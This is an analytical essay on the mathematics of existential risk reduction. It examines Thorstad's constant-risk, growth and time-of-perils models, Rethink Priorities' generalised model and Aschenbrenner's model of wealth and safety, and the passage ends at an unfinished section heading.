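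An action that eliminated existential risk forever would have infinite value in the model, because the future would consist of endless centuries each worth v. Thorstad acknowledges this in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* and replies that he knows of no proposed action that could eliminate the risk forever. Muñoz Morán shows that the expected value of the future is finite if every century has the same value and the risk settles at any level above zero, however low. Infinite value is also doubtful on physical grounds because humanity can only ever reach a finite amount of space, as Thorstad notes in a more general discussion of infinite value.

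### What the model leaves out

The model includes no reason why the risk should stay constant. Sittler describes one world in which it might, using Bostrom's image of an urn full of possible technologies. Every ball people have drawn so far has been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but a black ball would probably destroy civilisation. If the urn never runs out, each new draw carries some danger, however well people have learned to handle earlier technologies. But constant risk is hard to believe if most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, because people who had survived another thousand centuries would have strong evidence that they had those causes under control.

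Even a constant risk far below 20% a century may be too pessimistic. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of Muñoz Morán's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³. The discussion objects that using this rate practically means assuming that a long-lived, technologically advanced civilisation is impossible.

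The model also treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, although the term covers outcomes such as a permanent global tyranny. Thorstad thinks that on many natural ways of including these outcomes, reducing risk does not become more important, and a simple case supports him. Suppose that a catastrophe leaves the survivors with a future worth L, whichever century it strikes in. If it strikes now, humanity gets L. If humanity avoids it this century, it can expect good centuries worth v/r in total, followed by the catastrophe and L. The difference is still v/r, so a relative reduction this century is still worth fv, even if L is negative because life under the tyranny is worse than nothing (own arithmetic). L makes no difference because, on this model, the catastrophe is practically certain to come eventually and the action only postpones it.

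The model leaves out disasters that humanity might recover from. This omission would be harmless if recovery were always complete. The argument for giving priority to extinction assumes that any catastrophe short of extinction leaves the size of the population unchanged in the long run. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a forum summary of a chapter by Alexandrie and Eden, explains why they doubt that this can be taken for granted. A disaster that left the population permanently smaller would reduce the value of every later century. On the constant-risk model, one that permanently halved the value of each century would destroy half as much value as extinction, so preventing it would be worth more than preventing an extinction that was less than half as likely (own arithmetic).

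*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can substantially improve the long-term future without making humanity likelier to survive, so people who take a long-term view should not concentrate on existential risk alone. The constant-risk model can represent such actions only if we let v change. Making every century 1% better would then be worth 0.04v at 20% risk and about 10v at 0.1% risk. A permanent 1% cut in risk would be worth 0.05v and about 10v, respectively (own arithmetic). Lasting improvements in people's lives can therefore be worth about as much as lasting improvements in safety. At low risk, either is worth more than removing all of this century's risk.

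All these results assume that v is positive. As Sittler points out, if most of the future were bad, helping humanity survive would generally do more harm than good. The results also assume that v stays the same from century to century, although later centuries may well contain more people, living longer and better lives.

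## Letting the value of later centuries grow

If later centuries are worth more than this one, then surviving this century is worth more than the constant-risk model implies, and so is any action that makes survival more likely. Ord and Adamczewski considered only linear growth in value. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds faster kinds of growth and finds that they raise the value of reducing risk far more on optimistic views of risk than on pessimistic ones.

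### Linear, quadratic and cubic growth

Count the present century as the first. If value grows linearly, the second century is worth 2v and the hundredth 100v. If it grows quadratically, they are worth 4v and 10,000v, and if it grows cubically, 8v and a million v. A century still counts only if humanity survives it, so the future is worth

V = v[(1 − r) + 2ᵏ(1 − r)² + 3ᵏ(1 − r)³ + …]

where k is 1 for linear growth, 2 for quadratic and 3 for cubic. An action that cuts only this century's risk is still worth V × fr/(1 − r). The table gives the value of a one-tenth cut. The figures are Thorstad's, apart from the first row, which repeats the constant-risk model.

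| Growth in value | Value of a relative cut f | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk | 0.02% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | fv(6 − 6r + r²)/r³ | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Even for pessimists who put the risk at 20%, cubic growth makes the cut about 600 times as valuable as it would be with no growth. But it raises the value vastly more for someone who puts the risk at 0.02%.

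At low risk, all the formulas in the table are close to f × k!/rᵏ times v, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. At 20% risk this approximation is somewhat too high, giving 75v instead of 60.5v for cubic growth. The formula takes this form because humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries, and a century that far ahead is worth about (1/r)ᵏ times as much as this one. The factor k! comes from futures much longer than average, which matter more when growth is faster.

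A tenfold increase in risk therefore divides the value of the cut by about ten under linear growth, a hundred under quadratic growth and a thousand under cubic growth. On the figures in the table, raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% under quadratic growth divides the value by 11,100, although Thorstad's text gives the factor as "almost 10,000". Pessimists can't easily avoid this loss of value by assuming still faster growth of this kind. For a one-tenth cut in a 20% risk to be worth a million v, value would have to grow with the seventh power of time, which would make the tenth century worth ten million v (own arithmetic).

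### How soon cubic growth could begin

The usual argument for cubic growth comes from space settlement. If ships leave in every direction at a fixed speed, the region they settle is a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses this to model the long-run growth of humanity's resources. He also considers the case where humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing, which would roughly match the first row of the table.

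Thorstad urges caution about cubic growth because a spacefaring population would have to be remarkably determined to keep expanding in all directions for many centuries. The expansion would also have to start soon to help a pessimist. If value stayed at v for ten centuries before cubic growth began, the one-tenth cut in a 20% risk would be worth 6.6v instead of 60.5v, and after a delay of twenty centuries it would be worth 0.8v. At 0.02% risk, a delay of twenty centuries would reduce the value of the same proportional cut by less than 1% (own arithmetic).

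The optimist's figure depends instead on growth continuing for an extremely long time. At 0.02% risk, the century that contributes most to the expected value of the future is roughly the 15,000th, about one and a half million years from now. At 20% risk it is the 13th, which humanity has about a one-in-eighteen chance of surviving (own arithmetic). The 75 billion v in the table is therefore only as credible as the assumption that cubic growth lasts more than a million years.

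### Exponential growth

Under exponential growth, each century is a times as valuable as the one before, so it contributes a(1 − r) times as much to the expected value of the future. If a(1 − r) is less than 1, the contributions shrink and the sum is finite. Otherwise they never shrink and the sum diverges (grows without limit). At 20% risk per century, the threshold is a = 1.25, which is growth of 25% a century, or only about 0.22% a year (own arithmetic).

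Below that line, growth makes little difference. By Thorstad's calculation, a one-tenth cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.2v if value grows by 10% a century and 0.6v if it grows by 20%. (He calls these annual rates, but his formula applies them per century.) Even at 24% a century, the cut is worth only 3.1v (own arithmetic). Its value is infinite if growth outpaces risk forever, and otherwise modest.

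Economists' estimates of output growth are far above the rate needed for the sum to diverge. Thorstad cites an estimate that output per person will grow by 2.1% a year this century. If value grew that fast forever, it would multiply by eight every century, and the sum would diverge at any risk below about 87% a century (own arithmetic). Pessimism would then not undermine the astronomical value thesis.

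Thorstad replies that such growth cannot last. At 2.1% a year, output per person would rise from about $12,000 today to more than $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Growth has been exponential for only the last few centuries, after a vastly longer period of slower growth, and he says no economist projects exponential growth to continue indefinitely.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that value can grow exponentially forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources within humanity's reach can grow at most with the cube of time in the long run. Exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth, so value could keep growing exponentially only if people got exponentially more of it from each unit of matter and energy, without end.

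These limits count against *endless* exponential growth. But a few centuries of it would not violate any of them, and a pessimist may not need it to last longer.

### An early jump in value

Suppose that each century is worth v for the next T centuries, that the value then jumps to M times as much, and that it stays there. The risk remains 20% throughout. Humanity has a (1 − r)ᵀ chance of surviving until the jump, and from then on it faces the same future as in the constant-risk model, except that each century is worth Mv. The gain that a cut in this century's risk brings from the centuries after the jump is therefore

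fM(1 − r)ᵀ × v

If M is a million and T is five, humanity has a 33% chance of reaching the jump. Cutting risk by one-tenth is then worth about 33,000v (own arithmetic). The centuries before the jump add less than 0.1v.

So a pessimist can reach very large values without assuming that risk ever falls. Thorstad's growth models don't show this because value in them rises too slowly at first. Under cubic growth, no century is worth a million v until the hundredth, and at a constant 20% risk humanity has about one chance in five billion of surviving that long. With an early jump, pessimism also lowers the value of the cut much less. At 0.02% risk, the same jump would make the cut worth about 100,000v, only three times as much as at 20%, whereas under cubic growth the difference was more than a billionfold (own arithmetic).

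The value of later centuries could grow gradually. Growth of about 2.8% a year, not much more than the 2.1% estimate for output, would multiply it by a million within five centuries. Even if the rich period lasted only one century, the cut in risk would be worth about 6,600v (own arithmetic).

### A short but very rich future

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the informal version of this argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). The post replies to another of Thorstad's papers, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which criticises published estimates of the value of reducing risk. Bentham's Bulldog mainly argues that risk might fall to almost nothing. But he adds that the case for reducing it would still hold even if a spacefaring civilisation were certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years, because an inventive civilisation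 might find ways to create enormous value every year, for instance by running large numbers of happy *digital minds*, conscious beings that exist as computer programs.

The 10,000 years are the weak part of the example. A civilisation with a 20% risk per century would almost never last a hundred centuries. To have even a 50% chance, it would need a risk below 0.7% per century (own arithmetic). His scenario therefore includes a large fall in risk. The argument does not need this fall, however, because most of the gain from an early jump comes within a few centuries.

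Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that someone convinced by this argument might care more about speeding up space development. This concession is bigger than it looks, because in the example above, bringing the jump forward by one century would raise humanity's chance of reaching it from 33% to 41%. That would be worth about 330,000v, as much as removing this century's risk entirely. Bringing it forward by just ten years would be worth about 30,000v, nearly as much as the one-tenth cut, although the gain would disappear if the haste added about two percentage points to this century's risk (own arithmetic). Pessimists can defend the astronomical value thesis this way, but speeding up progress may then be a serious rival to reducing risk.

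### Whether wealth turns into welfare

A millionfold rise in wealth is much easier to imagine than a millionfold rise in value. Thorstad points out that although Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than he is, it doesn't follow that Musk's life goes a million times better.

Value could grow far more slowly than wealth. Suppose that every tenfold rise in wealth added the value of an average life today to each person's life. Even on this seemingly generous assumption, a millionfold rise in wealth would make each life only seven times as valuable. If the population stayed the same and the jump came after five centuries, the one-tenth cut would be worth 0.3v instead of 33,000v. To make up the difference, humanity would need about 143,000 times as many people, or more than a thousand trillion (own arithmetic).

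Economic growth could lead to such numbers if people had more children whenever they had more resources, as Thomas Malthus thought they would. Thorstad says most economists think this link no longer exists and may never return.

### Evidence on future population

Birth rates support him. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that world fertility may already have fallen below the level needed to replace each generation. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their figure as at most 2.19 children per woman, against the 2.20 needed, and they acknowledge that so small a difference is subject to measurement error. They expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, while the United Nations' medium projection puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084. This disagreement hardly matters for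 the value of the long-run future, because even the higher peak is less than a third above today's population (own arithmetic).

What happens afterwards matters much more. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) follow the UN's medium projection to 2100 and then assume that fertility in every country converges over a few decades to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion more people would then ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350. The exact rate makes little difference. At 1.8 children per woman, 23% of all human lives would be still to come, compared with 14% at 1.0.

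At the 2022 rate, thirty billion births would take about two centuries. If value is proportional to births, the whole future would be worth only about 2v, even with no risk of catastrophe. That is half of what the constant-risk model gives at a risk of 20% a century (own arithmetic).

A lasting decline would also reverse Thorstad's pattern. If each century were worth half as much as the one before, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.03v at 20% risk but only 0.00004v at 0.02% (own arithmetic). Later catastrophes would destroy little because later centuries would hold little value. Higher risk would therefore matter mainly because a one-tenth cut would lower the chance of catastrophe now by more. Pessimism would then make reducing risk more valuable, as people first expected, but nowhere near astronomically valuable.

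Nobody can be confident about birth rates centuries from now. Geruso and Spears present 1.66 as an illustration, not a prediction. They cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance that fertility will stay below replacement until 2300, leaving a 10% chance of recovery. They know of no population that has fallen to low fertility and then returned to a lasting rate high enough to prevent decline. That is real evidence against a recovery, but it covers a few generations at most. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Spears and Geruso dismiss the possibility that future generations will want different things. The blogger jefftk (2023), in *Perpetually Declining Population?*, notes that almost any continuation of their chart of births looks wild. This is equally true of the continuations that longtermists hope for.

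A shrinking population could also postpone a jump in value. Geruso warns in an outline of the published chapter, *depopulation and longtermism*, that a depopulating world might not sustain the material progress of the past century, and that a disaster would more easily wipe out a small population. Either effect would reduce humanity's chance of reaching the jump.

Most of this evidence does not apply to digital minds, because their numbers would not depend on how many children people want. But such minds would have to be capable of welfare, and someone would have to choose to create them in huge numbers and make their lives good. Bentham's Bulldog himself is "pretty skeptical" that people will use the resources of space to maximise the number of happy minds. He argues that even a 1% chance of their doing so lowers the expected value only a hundredfold, which matters little when there could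 be 10⁵² future people.

That reply works less well for a short future. He explains that estimates of such enormous populations normally rely on humanity lasting for a very long time, so a defender of the short, rich future can't simply use them. If we start from 33,000v instead, a 1% chance leaves about 330v (own arithmetic). That is still a lot, but a few more doubts of the same size would leave very little.

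### How large and how soon

Someone who relies on an early jump needs estimates of both M and T, because a later jump must be larger to have the same effect. For a one-tenth cut in a constant 20% risk to be worth a million v, the jump would have to multiply value by about 30 million if it came after five centuries, 93 million after ten and 700 billion after fifty. Each extra century raises the required size by a quarter (own arithmetic). The estimate of M must also be of welfare, not output or energy use, and it should include the chance that people survive but never make the jump.

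The level of risk after the jump matters much less than the jump's date. If risk rose to 50% a century from then on, the cut in the original example would still be worth about 8,200v. Someone who expects a millionfold jump at the end of this century can value the cut at 80,000v, but someone who expects the jump only after 5,000 years of space settlement would value the cut at about 1.5v (own arithmetic).

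## Letting risk fall after a dangerous period

Pessimists don't have to believe that the risk will stay at 20% a century. Many of them hold the time of perils hypothesis, that we live in an unusually dangerous time and our descendants, if we have any, will be much safer. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets life evolves, intelligence emerges, and intelligent beings soon invent technology that can save or take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations limit its use and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In a separate report, Rethink Priorities traces the idea to Parfit as well as Sagan.

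### Thorstad's model

Thorstad assumes that the risk is r in each of the next N centuries, which make up the perilous period. If humanity survives them, the risk drops permanently to r_l. Every century is still worth v.

Let V_SAFE be the value of a future in which the risk is r_l from the start. By the constant-risk formula,

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

This is 999v if the later risk is 0.1% a century, and 9,999v if it is 0.01%.

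As before, an action that cuts only this century's risk, by a fraction f, raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving brings the rest of the perilous period, in so far as humanity lives through it, and a (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ chance of reaching safety. The perilous centuries, counting this one, are worth v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r to someone who is sure of surviving this one. Adding the value of the safe period and multiplying by fr gives the value of the action:

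fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V_SAFE

(*High risk, low reward* labels this sum V[W], its symbol for the value of the whole future. Thorstad has the right label, V[X], in the working paper.)

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous period. It can never exceed fv, the action's value when risk was constant. The part after the plus sign is the gain from the safe period. Thorstad calls it the "crucial factor" because any astronomical value must come from it.

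For a cut from 20% to 18%, with a perilous period of two centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the perilous period contributes 0.036v. The safe period contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or 15.98v. The total is about 16v, or 160 times what the same cut was worth under constant risk. Thorstad's table gives the value for other cases:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
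|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

His text mistakenly gives 160v for the case with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but 160v is the value for a later risk of 0.01%.

### A short perilous period and a very low later risk

The table shows that the gain is large only if the perilous period is short and later risk is low. Each extra century of peril lowers the chance of reaching safety by a fifth, so ten extra dangerous centuries almost exactly cancel the benefit of a tenfold fall in later risk (own arithmetic). With fifty dangerous centuries, the cut is worth about 0.1v in every row of the table, the same as if risk never fell.

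Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will probably live a long and happy life if she survives it. Her chance of surviving the weekend is 64%, and she should spend a great deal on getting through it. If she faces the same daily risk for a year, her chance of survival is less than one in 10³⁵. She will almost certainly die whatever she does, so it makes more sense to spend her money on enjoying the time she has. The year-long case is far more extreme than anything in the table, since humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries at 20% risk per century (own arithmetic). Even that chance is small enough to make the safe period nearly irrelevant at the later risks he considers.

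The later risk must also be very low. At 1% per century, which many people would call safe, the cut is worth only 1.6v even if the danger ends after two centuries. For the cut to be worth a million v, the later risk would have to be about 1.6 in 100 million per century if the perilous period lasted two centuries, and about 2.7 in a billion if it lasted ten (own arithmetic).

Ord estimates the risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 a century. If humanity eliminated every danger of its own making but not the natural ones, the later risk would be 0.01% a century and the cut would be worth 160v. For the cut to be worth a million v with constant value, people would have to make even the natural risk thousands of times smaller (own arithmetic).

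The low risk also has to last. Suppose the later risk is 0.01% per century, but each safe century carries a 1% chance of a permanent return to 20% risk. The safe period is then worth about 103v instead of 9,999v, and the cut is worth 1.7v instead of 160v. If each relapse lasted only one century, the cut would be worth about 7.7v (own arithmetic). A defender of the hypothesis therefore needs both evidence that the present dangers will pass and a reason to think that new ones of similar size will hardly ever appear.

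Growth in value makes both conditions easier to meet. If value grows linearly from now on, the cut worth 16v becomes worth about 16,000v, and if it grows quadratically, about 32 million v (own arithmetic). Thorstad accepts that growth combined with a short perilous period could produce astronomical value. But if the perilous period approaches fifty centuries, or the later risk approaches 1%, he finds it very hard to see how any further change to the model could make the value astronomical.

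His own growth models can do it in some cases. With fifty perilous centuries, a later risk of 0.01% and quadratic growth, the cut in risk is worth about 700,000v. With two perilous centuries, a later risk of 1% and cubic growth, it is worth nearly ten million v (own arithmetic). Growth would have to continue for a couple of million years in the first example and tens of thousands of years in the second, so these results are open to all the doubts about lasting growth. They do show that what counts as "very low" risk depends on how fast value will rise.

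### When pessimism helps

Thorstad observes that the whole future is worth more when the perilous period is shorter and when the risk during it is lower. He says the value of reducing risk follows the same trends. That is right for the length of the period but only partly right for the level of risk.

The risk r enters the crucial factor twice, as this century's risk and as the risk in the other perilous centuries. As under constant risk, raising the first increases the factor and raising the second decreases it. For a perilous period of N centuries, the product, r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, is greatest when r equals 1/N. A relative reduction therefore becomes more valuable as the risk rises, but only up to 50% if the period lasts two centuries and 5% if it lasts twenty.

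If risk falls to 0.1% per century after two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 2v when the risk in each perilous century is 2% and 16v when it is 20%. With twenty perilous centuries, the same cut is worth 1.4v at 2% and 0.4v at 20% (own arithmetic). So a pessimist who thinks the danger will soon be over can say, as most people wanted to at the outset, that a high risk makes safety work more important. This depends on comparing relative reductions. With two perilous centuries, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 8v at 20%, slightly less than the 9.8v it is worth at 2% (own arithmetic).

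Besides reducing the present risk, we could benefit from a safe future by reaching it sooner or making it safer still. In the same example, ending the perilous period one century early would be worth about 160v, as much as removing this century's risk completely. Permanently lowering the later risk by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%, would be worth 71v, more than four times the value of cutting the present risk by a tenth (own arithmetic). Few people have any idea how to lower the later risk permanently, but preparing for a safer future could be worth more than it seems.

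### Must the fall be sudden?

In Thorstad's model, risk drops from 20% to its final level between one century and the next. A gradual decline is more plausible, and some gradual declines support the astronomical value thesis nearly as well.

Suppose the risk in the nth century is 20% divided by n, counting this century as the first, so it is 20% now, 10% in the next century, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. Humanity then has a 54% chance of surviving ten centuries, compared with 11% under constant risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 43v over a million years and about 10,700v over a billion years (ten million centuries), even though no century is worth more than this one (own arithmetic).

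The table compares this with other declines in risk over the same ten million centuries (own calculations). In each case, the risk starts at 20%, and the action cuts this century's risk by a tenth but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

| How the risk changes | Risk in the tenth century | Chance of surviving all ten million | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 20% | Practically zero | 0.1v |
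| Falls by 1% of its level each century | 18% | 7 in ten billion | 0.1v |
| 20% divided by the century's number | 2% | 3.4% | 10,700v |
| Falls by 10% of its level each century | 7.7% | 12% | 30,000v |
| 20% divided by the square of the century's number | 0.2% | 70% | 175,000v |
| Halves each century | 0.04% | 65% | 163,000v |

If the risk falls steadily but by only 1% of its level each century, humanity will almost certainly die out before the decline makes much difference, and the cut is worth no more than under constant risk. A decline of 10% each century is much better, although the risk in the tenth century is still nearly four times as high as it would be if we divided 20% by the century's number. Its advantage comes later, when the risk becomes negligible.

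Every large number in this table depends on the risk continuing to fall towards zero. If it levels off above zero, most of the value disappears. Adding a constant risk of 0.01% a century to the case with a 10% decline lowers the value of the cut from 30,000v to about 30v (own arithmetic). The condition about later risk therefore also applies to gradual declines. In both models, the value depends mainly on the level the risk finally reaches and whether humanity is likely to survive until then.

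Some people expect the risk to approach zero. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in Rethink Priorities' report on the time of perils, thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will do so "within a few centuries if civilization survives", partly because well-designed AI would block other threats. This is a stronger claim than saying that the risk will fall a long way.

### Surviving for ever

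If humanity faces a constant risk of extinction, however small, its chance of surviving for ever is "exactly zero" (*Survival Strategies*, 2008). But if the risk falls fast enough that the risks of all the centuries add up to a finite sum, the chance of surviving for ever is positive, provided no single century is certain to end in catastrophe.

A finite sum is enough because, after some point, the remaining risks must add up to less than 1. The chance of a catastrophe ever happening after that point is at most their sum, so some chance of escaping remains. A finite sum is also necessary, because the chance of surviving a risk of r is at most e⁻ʳ. The chance of surviving a series of risks is therefore at most e raised to minus their sum, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit.

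If the risk in century n is 20% divided by n, catastrophe is certain eventually, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the risk is 20% divided by n², humanity has a 70% chance of surviving forever, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum. If the risk instead starts at 20% and falls by 1% of its level each century, the risks still have a finite sum, 20, but the chance of surviving forever is only about seven in ten billion (own arithmetic).

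*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong 2012) describes one way to make risk fall like this. A being makes copies of itself in different places, each with its own independent chance of being destroyed. If the number of copies stays fixed, they will eventually all be destroyed at once. But the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time for the being to have some chance of surviving for ever. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of being destroyed per century, and survivors replace the lost copies before the next century. With nine copies by the thousandth century and eighteen by the millionth, the chance of losing every copy in that century would be below one divided by the square of the century's number (own arithmetic).

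Copies are an easy form of protection only if the dangers to them are independent. If a single danger had a fixed chance each century of destroying every copy at once, extinction would again be certain eventually, no matter how many copies there were.

If humanity has a positive chance of surviving forever and every century is worth at least v, the expected value of the future is infinite. It can also be infinite when the chance of surviving forever is zero. For example, if the risk in each century is 20% divided by the century's number, the chance of surviving falls so slowly that the expected number of centuries is infinite (own arithmetic). Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value is finite if the risk settles above zero and value either grows no faster than a fixed power of time or levels off at a cap. The proof doesn't cover risks that decline to zero or value that grows exponentially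 without a cap.

It also takes the final level of risk as known. A comment in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* points out that if we are uncertain about that level and it could be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected value may be infinite even though the actual value is certain to be finite. For example, if the final risk were equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1%, the average of V_SAFE would be infinite (own arithmetic). Physical limits on how long humanity can last and how far it can spread would make all these values finite, but they could still be enormous.

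### Rethink Priorities' generalised model

Thorstad changes one assumption at a time. Muñoz Morán's year-by-year model allows any sequence of risks and any sequence of values. Rethink Priorities published the model with code that lets readers enter their own assumptions.

In one worked example, the risk is 20% over the first hundred years and about 1% a century after that, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. Without the 10,000-year limit, it would be worth about 45 years (own arithmetic).

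The main results combine five paths for value with four for risk. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a cap. Risk can stay constant, drop once after a time of perils, decline exponentially towards a floor, or include two "great filters", periods of unusually high risk that are each followed by a safer period. The time of perils is the special case with one filter. Muñoz Morán suggests that AI might be the first filter, and that later ones might include escaping the dying sun or meeting hostile aliens.

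The table gives the value of removing a ten-thousandth of the risk for 50 years, measured in years of the world's present value.

| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0047 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| Time of perils | 0.088 | 9.1 | 1,820 | 546,000 | 86,200 |
| Two great filters | 0.073 | 7.4 | 1,470 | 441,000 | 69,900 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0050 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 2,030 |

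The result depends most on how value grows, but the size of this effect depends on the risk. Replacing constant value with cubic growth multiplies the value of the action by about 700 under constant risk and by about six million under the time of perils (own arithmetic). Muñoz Morán's text gives the second figure as 11 million, which doesn't match the results. It also gives the top of the range as two billion years of value, although the largest result is about 2.5 million years, for an action whose effects last 2,000 years.

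Under constant risk, logistic growth is worth over 500 times as much as cubic growth, because value rises sharply while humanity still has a fair chance of being alive. If risk falls, cubic growth is worth more. This fits the earlier finding that pessimists who expect no fall in risk need an early jump in value. The two ways of defending the astronomical value thesis therefore work best under different assumptions about growth.

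With constant value, the exponential decline makes the action only 5% more valuable than it would be under constant risk, and even with cubic growth only about 65% more valuable (own arithmetic). These figures depend on Muñoz Morán's default rate of decline and floor, and he warns that they can mislead because the calculation stops after about 100,000 years. They show that a decline can be too slow or too shallow to help much, but they don't show that only sudden falls matter.

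A second great filter lowers the value by just under a fifth (own calculation), although the text gives a figure of about a quarter. One more dangerous period therefore doesn't seriously weaken the astronomical value thesis. The relapses in the earlier example lowered the value much more because they never stopped.

Extending an action's effects adds less value once the dangerous period has passed. With constant value and a time of perils, extending the effects from 5 to 50 years makes the action ten times as valuable, but extending them from 50 to 500 years slightly more than doubles its value, because much less risk is left to reduce. If the effects last 2,000 years, the action is worth about 22% more with two filters than with one (own arithmetic), presumably because it still reduces risk during the second filter.

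Muñoz Morán cautions that there is very little data to fit such a model to, so its exact numbers deserve little weight. Comparing the rows and columns is more useful. Vast values appear only when several favourable assumptions hold together, above all that risk falls a lot and that value keeps growing long afterwards.

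## Judging whether wealth will drive risk down

The time of perils hypothesis needs a reason to expect risk to fall far and stay low. One proposed reason is that people buy more safety as they grow richer. According to Harris, Thorstad considers this the best argument for the hypothesis, although he doesn't accept it.

The argument is adapted from environmental economics. When a poor country industrialises, its air and rivers usually get dirtier. Once people have enough goods, they may care more about their health and surroundings than about having more goods, so they pay for cleaner power stations and accept stricter rules, and pollution falls. A graph of pollution against income is therefore shaped like an upside-down U, which economists call the environmental Kuznets curve.

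### Aschenbrenner's model

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied this idea to existential risk, and the working-paper version, Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential risk and growth*, again found that risk could rise and then fall. In the model, some people produce ordinary consumption and others produce safety, such as cleaner energy, secure laboratories or better locks on nuclear weapons. Each sector also has researchers, who make its workers more productive. The annual risk of catastrophe is

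δ = δ₀ × C^ε / H^β

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total safety output and δ₀ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the risk by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%.

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β. World output and technological risk both seem to have grown enormously over the past century, even though the share of effort devoted to safety has apparently risen. He admits he found no good data on safety spending. With his illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, doubling both consumption and safety output would raise the annual risk by 7%. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubled, safety output would have to be two and a half times as large (own arithmetic).

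Safety therefore has to grow faster than consumption, and the model gives a reason why it might. A person who consumes c has wellbeing of

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where ū is a constant and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth only about a third as much to someone twice as rich. But that person still has a whole life to lose. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at $80,000. Someone who consumes $80,000 would value it at about $800,000 (own arithmetic). So richer people will give up a larger share of their consumption for safety, even if they care little about the distant future.

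This is enough to end the danger only if research is also productive enough to make safety cheaper. More people means more researchers and more ideas, so population growth raises output per person. Let q be the long-run percentage growth in output per person from each 1% of population growth. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of q between 0.5 and 2. The table shows what eventually happens to the annual risk.

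| Effect of consumption compared with safety | Fixed share of effort on safety | Best policy if γ is 1 or less | Best policy if γ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| ε above β, but (ε − β)/β below q | Grows without limit | Settles above zero | Falls to zero |
| (ε − β)/β above q | Grows without limit | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

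The Kuznets curve belongs to the middle row, with γ above 1. Risk rises at first because both sectors are growing and most people still work on consumption. It falls once enough of them have moved to safety work.

Most estimates of γ are above 1, but they come from evidence such as asset prices and labour supply. We can only guess whether they hold for people thousands of times richer than anyone in the data. The condition on research is also in doubt. Aschenbrenner finds the bottom row "surprisingly possible", because research in many fields seems to be getting harder. If q and ε are both 0.5, any β below a third makes catastrophe inevitable.

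His simulation starts from an annual risk of 0.1% today, the rate the Stern Review used, with about 95% of workers producing consumption goods. Risk rises for centuries before it starts to fall. In the simulation, humanity has a 19.3% chance of never destroying itself. He notes that a prediction on this timescale is hard to test, because someone who looked only at the few centuries around the present would probably see only rising risk.

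The simulation also assumes that population grows by 1% a year. Over a thousand years, that would multiply the population about 20,000 times (own arithmetic), whereas demographers expect it to peak this century. Since economic growth in this model ultimately depends on population, falling birth rates could reduce how much safety the economy produces, as well as the number of people who would benefit from it.

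### How rich people would have to become

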